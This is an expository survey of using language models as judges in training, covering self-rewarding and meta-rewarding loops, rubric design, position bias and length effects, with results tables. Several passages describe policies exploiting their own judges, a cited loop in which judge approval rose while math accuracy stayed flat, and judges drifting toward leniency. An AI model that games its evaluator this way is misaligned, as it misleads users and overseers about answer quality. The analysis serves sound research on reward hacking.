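He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, measured how often several judges agreed with people when rating answers singly and when comparing them. These are the results for the smaller judges:

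| Judge | Summaries, rated singly | Summaries, compared | Helpful dialogue, rated singly | Helpful dialogue, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% | 65.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% | 61.0% | 70.2% | 66.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 67.4% | 70.7% | 66.7% |

Single ratings agreed with people more often in every case, by 0.2 to 7.5 points. But the test may be slightly unfair to comparisons. He and colleagues report agreement averaged over the two answer orders, so a judge that always chooses the second answer gets half credit. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities before deciding the winner, which can recover a preference from two conflicting verdicts.

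With a 72-billion-parameter judge and a 7-billion-parameter policy, He and colleagues also found that policies trained on single ratings needed a third to a fifth as many judge annotations as policies trained on comparisons. But the two groups of policies used different training algorithms, and their final results were often close. On summaries, for instance, a standard reinforcement learning method with ratings beat the starting model 80% of the time, and online DPO with comparisons beat it 78% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 88% and 90%, respectively.

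*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found the opposite about ratings. Two judges evaluated descriptions of a lander's behavior, and both were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so about half of the pairs within a training checkpoint tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Lee and colleagues' weighted mean would break some of these ties, but this would help little if the judge puts nearly all its probability on a single score. Whether rating works better than comparing may therefore depend on the judge's weakness. PaLM 2 XS, for example, had a severe position bias when comparing, which is a good reason to have it rate instead.

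Training a reward model can average out chance errors in a judge's individual verdicts, because the model is fitted to tens of thousands of them at once. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that averaged 88.6 on seven tests of judging, compared with 86.0 for the combined verdicts of the language models that had helped label its data. The reward model did better on a test of human preferences, 79.8 to 75.7, while the judges did better on tests of objective correctness. People had guided the labeling, however, so the reward model's overall lead came partly from their guidance and not just from averaging.

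A better test would train a reward model on PaLM 2 XS's single ratings and compare it with using those ratings directly. If direct feedback still worked better, the switch from comparing answers to rating them could not explain that advantage. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers would then show how much of the remaining difference was due to staleness. Lee and colleagues did not run these experiments, and position bias seems at least as likely as staleness to explain their result.

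### Direct comparisons of fresh answers

Guo and colleagues came closer to separating these causes. Their online DPO uses "online AI feedback", in which the judge labels pairs of answers that the policy has just generated during training. This method uses no reward model, but the judge compares answers instead of rating them.

As a control, they trained another policy with the same online DPO procedure but used the reward model from their RLAIF experiment to choose the better answer in each pair. Gemini Pro preferred this policy to the one trained with the judge less than 30% of the time. Since both policies learned from pairs of their own fresh answers with the same algorithm, the difference shows that the reward model gave worse feedback than the judge.

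This supports direct feedback, but not specifically at equal size. The judge was PaLM 2 L, and the reward model was probably PaLM 2 XS, if the researchers followed Lee and colleagues here too. A small model could have learned the large judge's preferences imperfectly even without staleness.

When Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS as both judge and policy, online AI feedback won fewer than half of its comparisons with the policy that used PaLM 2 L's distilled labels. In Lee and colleagues' study, direct feedback from PaLM 2 XS had looked at least as good as those distilled labels. The studies used different evaluators and training algorithms, so it is hard to be sure why their results differ. The difference is consistent with position bias holding the small judge back, because Guo and colleagues asked it to compare responses, while Lee and colleagues asked it to rate them. Guo and colleagues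 did not try distilled feedback from PaLM 2 XS, so their same-size result doesn't show which method is better at that size.

### Equal-size tests with newer models

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained a reward model and a judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same 40,500 human preference labels, then used each to train a policy of the same size. The judge also learned from the written explanations that came with the labels. Both stayed frozen during policy training.

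The researchers turned the judge's verdicts into rewards in several ways. The usual way is to have the judge compare a new answer with a reference answer from the current policy and use its probability for the new answer as the reward. But a judge that reasons before its verdict tends to become almost certain, so the probability says little about how much better the answer is. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried counting wins. For $m$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to one prompt, the reward is

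$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ y_j]$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and the sum is the number of other answers that the judge considers worse than $y_i$. With eight answers, the best can earn $7\alpha$ and the worst nothing. A cheaper version counts wins against a few fixed reference answers instead.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench (user requests) | MATH-500 (math problems) |
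|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward model's score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against the policy's other answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed reference answers | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

These figures are for policies that reason before answering. Using the judge's probability worked about as well as using the reward model. It did better on AlpacaEval and slightly worse on the other two tests. Counting wins was clearly better on all three. The math result is the most convincing, because the problems have known answers and a more appealing style would not help.

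Staleness is an unlikely explanation, since the judge and the reward model learned from the same old pairs. The larger gains came from changing how the judge's verdicts became rewards. But the experiment doesn't test distillation in the usual sense, because the reward model learned from people's labels, not the judge's. It also doesn't show that an untrained judge like PaLM 2 XS would do well at counting wins, because with that much position bias, many of the wins would be arbitrary.

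Aggarwal and colleagues also found that a judge worked better than a reward model, but their main judge had 32 billion parameters, the reward model 8 billion and the policy only 1.7 billion. More relevantly, a judge trained on the policy's own answers gave better results than one trained on another model's answers, or than a 120-billion-parameter model that they only prompted. So a judge whose scores are used directly may also need up-to-date training. They also concluded that the judge must be considerably more capable than the policy, which is discouraging for same-size feedback.

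One way to keep the judge up to date is to use the policy itself as the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the latest version of the policy scores its own answers at every step, using a rubric (a list of criteria) supplied with each prompt. The algorithm compares each score only with those of other answers to the same prompt, so a judge that became more lenient toward all of them equally would not distort the training. But its rising scores would no longer be evidence that the answers were improving.

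## How does a self-rewarding loop work, and what did the first one achieve?

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published the first self-rewarding loop in January 2024. Two rounds doubled a 70-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, from 9.94% to 20.44%. They also reported that the model became a better judge over those rounds, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

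Most of the method already existed. Some of the same researchers had run repeated rounds of DPO in 2023, with a fixed outside reward model choosing the pairs. The new step was to have the policy choose the pairs itself.

### The seed data and the rubric

Yuan and colleagues started the loop with the pretrained Llama 2 70B and two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them.

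The first set has 3,200 prompts, each with a top-ranked answer. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on this set alone gives the supervised baseline. The second set has 1,630 judging examples, which show the model how to grade. Each has a prompt, an answer and a rubric, followed by a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant has human rankings but no scores or justifications, so the researchers had the supervised baseline write them. They kept the results only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some of the examples scored 4, because the baseline gave that score most often.

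Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets together produced $M_1$, the loop's first policy and first judge.

Under the five-point rubric, an answer earns one point for each of these:

1. It is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete.
2. It addresses a substantial portion of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question usefully, whether or not an AI assistant seems to have written it.
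4. It is clearly from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
5. It fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous.

Adding up points in this way worked much better than an older prompt Yuan and colleagues tried, which described five levels of quality and asked the judge to pick one. The supervised baseline agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive rubric but only 26.6% with the older prompt, which also produced scores that were negatively correlated with the rankings. The researchers think the model struggled to break the multiple-choice version down into separate questions about the answer.

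None of the five points depends directly on whether an answer is true. "Expert knowledge" comes closest, but a judge could award that point to an answer that merely sounds expert. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a self-judging loop on math problems in which the judge's approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. The fourth point also rewards a manner of speaking. In one judging example, a person answered "Who are you?" by admitting to being a human pretending to be an assistant. The answer scored 1 out of 5, partly because it was not from an AI's perspective.

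### One round of the loop

A round begins with a batch of new prompts. $M_1$ writes four answers to each one, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ, and then scores every answer three times. If $s_k(y)$ is the $k$-th score of answer $y$, the reward and the resulting preference pair are

$$\bar r(y)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}s_k(y),\qquad y_w=\arg\max_{y}\ \bar r(y),\qquad y_l=\arg\min_{y}\ \bar r(y)$$

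where the maximum and minimum are over the four answers. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, the researchers discard the prompt. DPO on the remaining pairs turns $M_1$ into $M_2$. In the next round, $M_2$ writes and judges answers to prompts that the loop has not used before, and DPO on those pairs produces $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues call the three models iterations 1 to 3, but $M_1$ comes from supervised fine-tuning, so there are only two rounds of self-rewarding.

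One of their training prompts asks for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Suppose $M_1$ gave its four answers these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | None |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| C | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | Rejected |
| D | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Chosen |

D and C become the preference pair. DPO normally starts with the policy identical to the frozen reference model, so both answers have an implicit reward of zero and the loss on this pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of D by 2 and lowers that of C by 3. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

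DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher. A pair whose average scores differ by a full point counts the same as one whose averages differ by a third of a point, the smallest possible gap between averages of three whole-number scores. So a single sampled judgment of 4 instead of 3 can decide a pair.

The two answers in the real pair that Yuan and colleagues published for this prompt differ little. Both list the same eight tips, with two in a different order. The chosen answer names three editing apps and ends with advice to practice and experiment, while the rejected one suggests using a lamp indoors. The choice looks much like the noise that Yang and colleagues warned about. A policy can still learn from thousands of such pairs if the judge is right somewhat more often than it is wrong.

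The first round used about 5,000 prompts and produced 3,964 pairs. The second used about 15,000 and produced 6,942. At twelve judgments per prompt, the two rounds required around 60,000 and 180,000 judgments. The share of prompts that yielded a pair apparently fell from about 79% to 46%. Yuan and colleagues don't comment on this, but more ties are a plausible cause. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which later ran a version of the loop, found that the five-point scale often produced ties and that scores clustered closer to the maximum as training went on.

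### How much better did the answers get?

Yuan and colleagues compared each model with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and with the supervised baseline on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged the answers in both cases. In the comparisons with the baseline, it judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers also rated answers to 50 of the 256 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

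| Model | Training | Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | Wins and losses against the baseline (GPT-4) | Wins and losses against the baseline (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | Supervised fine-tuning on answers and judging examples | 9.94% | 30.5% – 30.9% | 28% – 46% |
| $M_2$ | DPO on 3,964 pairs from $M_1$ | 15.38% | 49.2% – 14.5% | 56% – 20% |
| $M_3$ | DPO on 6,942 pairs from $M_2$ | 20.44% | 62.5% – 9.8% | 66% – 18% |

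The remaining comparisons were ties, and without them $M_3$ beat the baseline in about 86% of GPT-4's judgments. $M_2$ also beat $M_1$, winning 55.5% of their comparisons and losing 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$, winning 47.7% and losing 12.5%. In the conference version of the paper, published in July 2024, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth model, which reached 22.97% on AlpacaEval 2.

The comparison with Llama 2-Chat 70B is perhaps the most impressive. Meta trained that model from the same pretrained Llama 2, using over a million human annotations, and it scored 13.87% on AlpacaEval 2. $M_1$ scored well below that, but $M_2$ scored above it after a single self-rewarding round. $M_3$ also beat Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%).

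None of these AlpacaEval figures is corrected for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 characters for $M_1$ to 2,552 for $M_3$. The human ratings have the same problem, since people can also prefer longer answers, and the raters may have been able to guess which answers came from the later models. Still, 33 wins and 9 losses in 50 comparisons is far too lopsided to be chance. The researchers' apparent preference for the baseline over $M_1$, with 23 wins and 14 losses, is less certain. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five if the models were equally good.

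The gains also varied by subject. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose in most categories, but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 for $M_1$ to 4.17 for $M_3$, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, and note that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning. The rubric may also have limited the gains in mathematics and reasoning, because a well-organized, confident solution with a wrong result could still get most of the points.

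### Why good answers alone were not enough

A simpler way to use the judge's scores is to fine-tune on the best answers, without rejected answers or DPO. Yuan and colleagues tried this by adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score of 5 to the original 3,200. The model won 29% of its comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%. They adjusted how heavily the new examples counted but found no setting that helped. The first DPO round had produced a clear gain with about a third as many examples.

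One likely reason is that a perfect score is only weak evidence that an answer is good. In a held-out set of human-ranked answers, with an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, people had ranked an answer first 41.5% of the time when $M_1$ gave it a perfect 5. Random picks would have been ranked first about 35% of the time. Fine-tuning on answers with perfect scores may therefore have been close to fine-tuning on the model's usual answers.

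Using pairs makes the judge's task easier because it only has to identify which of two answers to the same prompt is better, not how good either is in absolute terms. The best and worst of four answers should be the easiest two to tell apart.

### Did the judge improve too?

Yuan and colleagues measured each model's judging on the same held-out set, using several measures of agreement with the human rankings:

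| Measure | Supervised baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Prompts with all answers in the right order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

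Pairwise accuracy rose 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came before the loop started, from ordinary supervised learning on examples of judging that had been filtered using human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds added the other 3 points. The held-out set has 541 answers to about 190 prompts, which makes roughly 500 or more pairs, so 3 points is only 15 to 20 pairs.

The rank correlations are more favorable to the loop. The Spearman correlation rose by only 0.026 with the judging examples but by 0.070 over the two self-rewarding rounds. It is hard to know which measure to trust because they are difficult to reconcile. Kendall's correlation is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, an accuracy of 78.7% would correspond to a Kendall correlation of around 0.57, but $M_1$'s was 0.253. Ties must have been common, and the accuracy figure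 probably either leaves them out or counts them as correct. The share of prompts with every answer in the right order also suggests ties, since random guessing without ties would order three answers correctly one time in six, more often than $M_3$ did.

The judge probably improved a little during the loop, even though the pairs it trained on contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading an answer is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at grading.

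The held-out set also tests the judge on a different task from the one it performs in the loop. People wrote the answers in that set, which come from the same dataset as the judging examples. In the loop, the judge has to tell apart four of its own answers, which may differ as little as the two lists of photo tips. It could judge 81.7% of the human-written pairs correctly and be much less reliable on its own answers.

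Later tests suggest this concern is real. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* ran the loop for four rounds with Llama 3 8B, adding a rule that favored shorter answers when scores were close. It then tested the judge on 170 fixed pairs of answers written by the original Llama 3, using GPT-4's verdicts as the correct ones. Agreement with GPT-4 after each round was 56.5%, 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0%, so the judge was never much better than guessing and didn't steadily improve. In a second test, each model picked what it considered the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared those two. Agreement fell from 61.7% before the first round to 55.2% after it, then rose to 64.4% after the fourth, so most of the rise made up for the initial drop.

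In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the loop with two versions of Mistral 7B. They tested the judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known correct choices, and left out ties. The judge built on the plain pretrained model was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version was right about 60% of the time.

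Zhou and colleagues also compared each model's written verdicts with its implicit reward from DPO. The two disagreed on about half of all pairs, even pairs from the previous round, where the implicit reward should closely follow the labels the model had just learned from. In effect, the new judge rejected about half of the old judge's labels. Some of these changes could be corrections, but many of the labels were probably close to random, since a judge only slightly better than its predecessor would not overturn so many. The instruction-tuned Mistral still gained 12 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but almost nothing after controlling for length.

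These models were roughly a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B, so their results don't refute the original one. But they suggest that the original result depended on starting with a fairly capable judge.

Yuan and colleagues could have tested more directly whether the updated judge helped by keeping $M_1$ as the judge in the second round while $M_2$ wrote the answers, but they did not run this comparison. If the resulting model had done as well as $M_3$, the improvement in judging would have contributed nothing, and the second round's gain would have come from fresh answers and more pairs.

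### What came from outside the loop

The judging examples were the most important outside input. Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without them, starting from the supervised baseline. That model often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it succeeded, the score was usually 4. From the same number of prompts, the researchers got only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models trained on those pairs still beat the baseline but were far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$. Much of the benefit of the judging examples may have come from getting the model to produce usable, varied scores.

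The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which stayed fixed throughout. For each prompt, the researchers showed it eight examples, six from the seed data and two that it had written earlier, and then filtered out prompts that were too similar to existing ones or otherwise unsuitable. Llama 2-Chat wrote none of the answers and gave none of the scores. The loop could probably manage without it, because when the researchers gave $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ the same kind of examples in 30 trials, all three wrote new prompts every time. ($M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to carry on and answer them as well.)

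The researchers used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to help decide when to stop each round of training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare the new checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers. Lee and colleagues had also used an outside model to choose a checkpoint. Claude 2's comparisons were not part of the reward, but they could be used to end a round before the policy exploited its own judge's mistakes too much.

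## Can a model train itself to judge better?

Self-rewarding trains a model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024; EMNLP, November 2025), by Tianhao Wu, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, added a step that trains the judging directly. After four rounds, their model did better than one trained by self-rewarding, but most of the gain did not depend on the new step, and the judging improved only a little. A 2026 method in which the model learns to write its own grading criteria provides stronger evidence that a model can train itself to judge better.

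### How meta-rewarding works

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that could already follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the original loop. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 prompts.

In every round, the current model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times with the same five-point rubric as before. That makes 77 judgments per prompt, compared with 12 in the original loop. The average scores determine which two answers form the preference pair, as in self-rewarding.

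The new step produces preference pairs of *judgments*. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose eleven scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The same model then acts as a *meta-judge*. It is given the question, the answer, the rubric and two of the eleven judgments, and picks the more accurate judgment. It compares every pair in both orders, which can take 110 comparisons for one prompt.

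To limit position bias, a win counts for less in the position that wins more often. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the total numbers of wins in the first and second positions, the weights are

$$\omega_1=\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2},\qquad \omega_2=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}$$

Suppose judgments in the first position get 70% of all wins. A win in the first position then counts 0.3 points, and a win in the second counts 0.7. A judgment that beats another in both orders scores a full point from that pair. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first, each scores 0.3, so neither gains an advantage.

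The researchers add up these weighted wins in a table, where $B_{mn}$ is the credit that judgment $m$ earned against judgment $n$. They then find the Elo scores $\varepsilon$ (named after the chess rating system) that best explain the table:

$$\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\ \sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

This applies the Bradley-Terry model to judgments instead of answers. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores become the chosen and rejected ones. The meta-judge tended to prefer long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a length limit.

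Finally, DPO trains the model on both kinds of pairs. For a judgment pair, the input is the judging prompt and the two outputs are the written judgments, so training changes both the reasoning and the score that the model tends to give. The meta-judge gets no training of its own and changes only because it is the same model as the policy and the judge.

### The length rule

In the original loop, answers more than doubled in length. Wu and colleagues therefore treat answers with similar scores as equally good and use length to decide between them. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores among the seven answers, the chosen answer is the *shortest* one with a score of at least

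$$S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

and the rejected answer is the *longest* one with a score of at most $S_{\min}+\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$. The parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the two bands. With $\rho=0.32$ and average scores running from 3.6 to 4.6, the top band starts at 4.28. An answer with 1,700 characters and a score of 4.4 would then beat one with 2,400 characters and a score of 4.6.

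The researchers left the rule off ($\rho=0$) in the first round and instead dropped pairs whose chosen answer had more than 2,500 characters. They set $\rho$ to 0.32 in the next two rounds and 0.4 in the last. The rule kept length under control. Answers averaged 1,949 characters after the first round and 2,003 after the fourth.

They also ran self-rewarding with this rule as a comparison, but set $\rho$ differently, to zero for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth. The difference probably matters little for the final result, because raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the fourth round changed the length-controlled win rate only from 35.49% to 35.83%. The higher $\rho$ did, however, shorten the answers to 1,806 characters and lower the raw win rate from 35.37% to 31.95%.

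### Results over four rounds

The main tests were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult user questions, again with a version of GPT-4 as the evaluator.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard: self-rewarding | Arena-Hard: meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.92% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
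| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

The reported rise on AlpacaEval is 16.5 points, from 22.92% to 39.44%. About 2.5 of those points came from fine-tuning on the judging examples, before the first round. (Wu and colleagues got 24.57% when they measured the original model themselves, so part of this gain may come from a difference in test setup.) The four rounds of meta-rewarding added the other 14 points, but self-rewarding added 10 from the same starting point, so the meta-judge can account for about 4 points at most.

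Nearly all of that 4-point lead appeared in the fourth and last round. After the third, the two methods were 0.6 points apart, well within the expected error for 805 prompts. Self-rewarding then gained 0.6 points in the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained 4. The researchers had trained on judgment pairs only in the first two rounds, so if the meta-judge caused the late lead, it did so through a delayed effect of better judging. That is possible, but a change in the length setting or ordinary variation between training runs could also have contributed.

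The Arena-Hard results are closer. The 95% confidence intervals after round 4 are 26.8–31.2% for meta-rewarding and 25.3–29.5% for self-rewarding, so they overlap considerably. Self-rewarding's dip from 28.2% to 27.3% is also small enough to be noise.

The MT-Bench results are somewhat more favorable. Scores for the first turn of a conversation rose from 8.32 to 8.74 with meta-rewarding and to 8.38 with self-rewarding. Neither method trained the model on second turns, where scores fell from 7.91 to 7.84 with meta-rewarding and to 7.68 with self-rewarding.

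One side experiment suggests that an outside judge isn't necessarily better. In the first round, the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to choose the answer pairs. The resulting policy's length-controlled win rate was 24.63%, lower than before the round. The researchers suspect that this reward model favored long answers.

### Did the judging improve?

Besides measuring agreement with GPT-4, on pairs that each model chose itself and on the 170 fixed pairs, Wu and colleagues compared the judges with people's rankings of answers from Open Assistant. These are the rates of agreement after removing ties:

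| Model | Self-chosen pairs: self-rewarding | Self-chosen pairs: meta-rewarding | GPT-4's pairs: self-rewarding | GPT-4's pairs: meta-rewarding | People's rankings: self-rewarding | People's rankings: meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 61.03% | 61.03% | 56.49% | 56.49% | 64.18% | 64.18% |
| After judging examples | 73.51% | 73.51% | 51.79% | 51.79% | 64.59% | 64.59% |
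| Round 1 | 59.59% | 68.75% | 57.97% | 57.23% | 65.04% | 61.98% |
| Round 2 | 60.00% | 72.34% | 53.43% | 56.58% | 67.17% | 68.33% |
| Round 3 | 72.68% | 76.80% | 55.90% | 61.24% | 61.63% | 65.24% |
| Round 4 | 78.42% | 79.33% | 53.12% | 59.54% | 62.22% | 64.82% |

When each model chose its own pairs to judge, the model with judge training led by 12 points after two rounds, but the model without it had almost caught up by the fourth. Because the models chose different pairs, a model could also score higher by picking two answers that are easy to tell apart. That skill is useful in the loop, where the judge has to pick such pairs, but it isn't the same as judging a given pair more accurately.

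The fixed pairs avoid this problem. On them, meta-rewarding ended 6.4 points ahead of self-rewarding and 3 points ahead of the original model. With 170 pairs, those leads amount to about eleven and five pairs. They suggest an improvement, but the test is too small to establish one. The judge is also still weak, agreeing with GPT-4 less than 60% of the time.

The model's agreement with people peaked at 68.33% after the second round, then fell to 64.82%, almost exactly where it began. Wu and colleagues suggest that it fell because the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test.

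### How the meta-judge deteriorated

The meta-judge increasingly favored judgments with higher scores. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second.

A preference for high scores could easily reinforce itself. Suppose the eleven scores for an answer range from 3 to 5. If the meta-judge prefers a judgment with a 5 to one with a 3, DPO makes the model more likely to give that answer a 5. Choosing the answer with the most varied scores makes such gaps common. Because the meta-judge is the same model, training it to write generous judgments may also strengthen its preference for them.

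The judge's mean score on a fixed set of answers by the original model rose accordingly, from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. The answers had not changed, so the increase reflects leniency alone. This leniency is harmful because the scale ends at 5, which squeezes the scores of good and mediocre answers together near the top. It would do no harm if it raised every score equally.

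The model partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, which distinguished between good answers more finely than the rubric's whole points allow. The finer scores may help explain why agreement with people was highest after the second round, even though the meta-judge was by then choosing the higher score 98% of the time and no longer meaningfully assessing accuracy.

Position bias grew as well. Wu and colleagues' measure of it rose from 44% to 68% overall, and from 48% to 88% for judgments with the same score. They say this bias hindered further improvement in the third round. In rounds 3 and 4, the model trained only on answer pairs, so the experiment shows two rounds of judge training followed by two rounds of self-rewarding with the resulting judge. It doesn't show that a model can keep improving its judging this way.

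### Rewarding a judge for consistency

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, avoid the meta-judge by training the judge to agree with its own overall ranking. For each prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B writes four answers. It compares each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order, which makes 24 judgments. An answer's reward $R_A$ is based on its share of wins. Only comparisons between answers of similar length count, and a shorter winner earns more. The reward for a single judgment is

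$$R_J=\operatorname{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner})-R_A(\text{loser})\big)$$

A judgment gets a reward of 1 if the model chose the answer that ranks higher overall, and −1 if it chose the one that ranks lower. Suppose the model chooses answer A over answer B in three of four judgments. If A ranks higher overall, those three judgments get 1 each and the other gets −1. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on its answers and judgments together at every step, instead of in a few large rounds.

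On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the reward for judgments it reached only 54.50%, so judge training seems to account for 5.4 of the 7.5 points. This comparison tests judge training more directly than Wu and colleagues' does, because the rest of the method stayed the same. On the raw win rate, however, judge training accounts for only 4.4 of 14.8 points. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also improved, but by less, with its length-controlled win rate rising from 31.61% to 34.40%.

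The evidence that the judge became more accurate is weaker. The average reward for its judgments rose from 0.45 to 0.6, and Ou and colleagues interpret 0.6 as about 80% agreement with the overall ranking. But that ranking comes from the same judge. A judge that always preferred the more flattering answer would be perfectly consistent, and Ou and colleagues don't test theirs against people or known answers. More consistent judgments might still help by giving the policy a less noisy reward, even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

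They also ran the two older loops on Qwen3-8B. With meta-rewarding, the length-controlled win rate was 54.73% after the first round, then fell to 53.79%, 53.76% and 52.45% over the next three, ending where the model had started. Self-rewarding gave 51.29%, 50.00% and 51.21% over three rounds, all below the starting point.

These results suggest that the gains on Llama may not carry over to a newer and stronger model, but they aren't a full replication. Ou and colleagues left out the human-ranked judging examples because they wanted to compare methods without outside labels. They also split 5,000 prompts across the rounds, whereas Wu and colleagues used 5,000 in each round. Ou and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they were testing their own method and hoped it would win.

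### Other ways to update the judge

Several later methods update the judge along with the policy, but some of them don't reward it for judging well. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single Qwen2.5-3B model invents questions, answers them and scores the answers. Its performance improved by 4.54% on average across several benchmarks. The judge is rewarded only for putting its score in the right format. Training the other two roles could make it more accurate, but it could also become less accurate without losing any reward.

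Other methods depend on an outside evaluator. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to write rubrics for grading the answers. In one version, the model writes rubrics without outside supervision and is rewarded when they distinguish between its answers, cover different aspects of quality and help it revise its work. That version still produced gains, but the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the rubrics, so the labels weren't really the model's own.

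*J-Zero* (2026) starts with an existing reward model as the judge and updates it as the policy changes. In its comparison, updating the judge worked better than freezing it, and the paper credits the updates with sustaining the improvement. This supports keeping a judge up to date, though this judge had already been trained elsewhere to evaluate answers.

### Training a model to write its own rubrics

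*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thoroughly tested method of this kind. It splits judging into two parts. Qwen3-8B is the policy and also writes a separate rubric for each prompt, and a Qwen3-1.7B model uses the rubric to score answers. The scorer is much smaller than the policy and stays frozen, so only the rubrics can improve.

Training alternates between 50 steps on answers and 50 on rubrics. In the answer phase, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and earns the small judge's scores. In the rubric phase, the model learns from pairs consisting of a current answer $a^+$ and an answer $a^-$ that it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. It writes several rubrics for the prompt, and each rubric $r$ earns

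$$R(r)=0.7\,\big[J(r,a^+)-J(r,a^-)\big]+0.3\,F(r)$$

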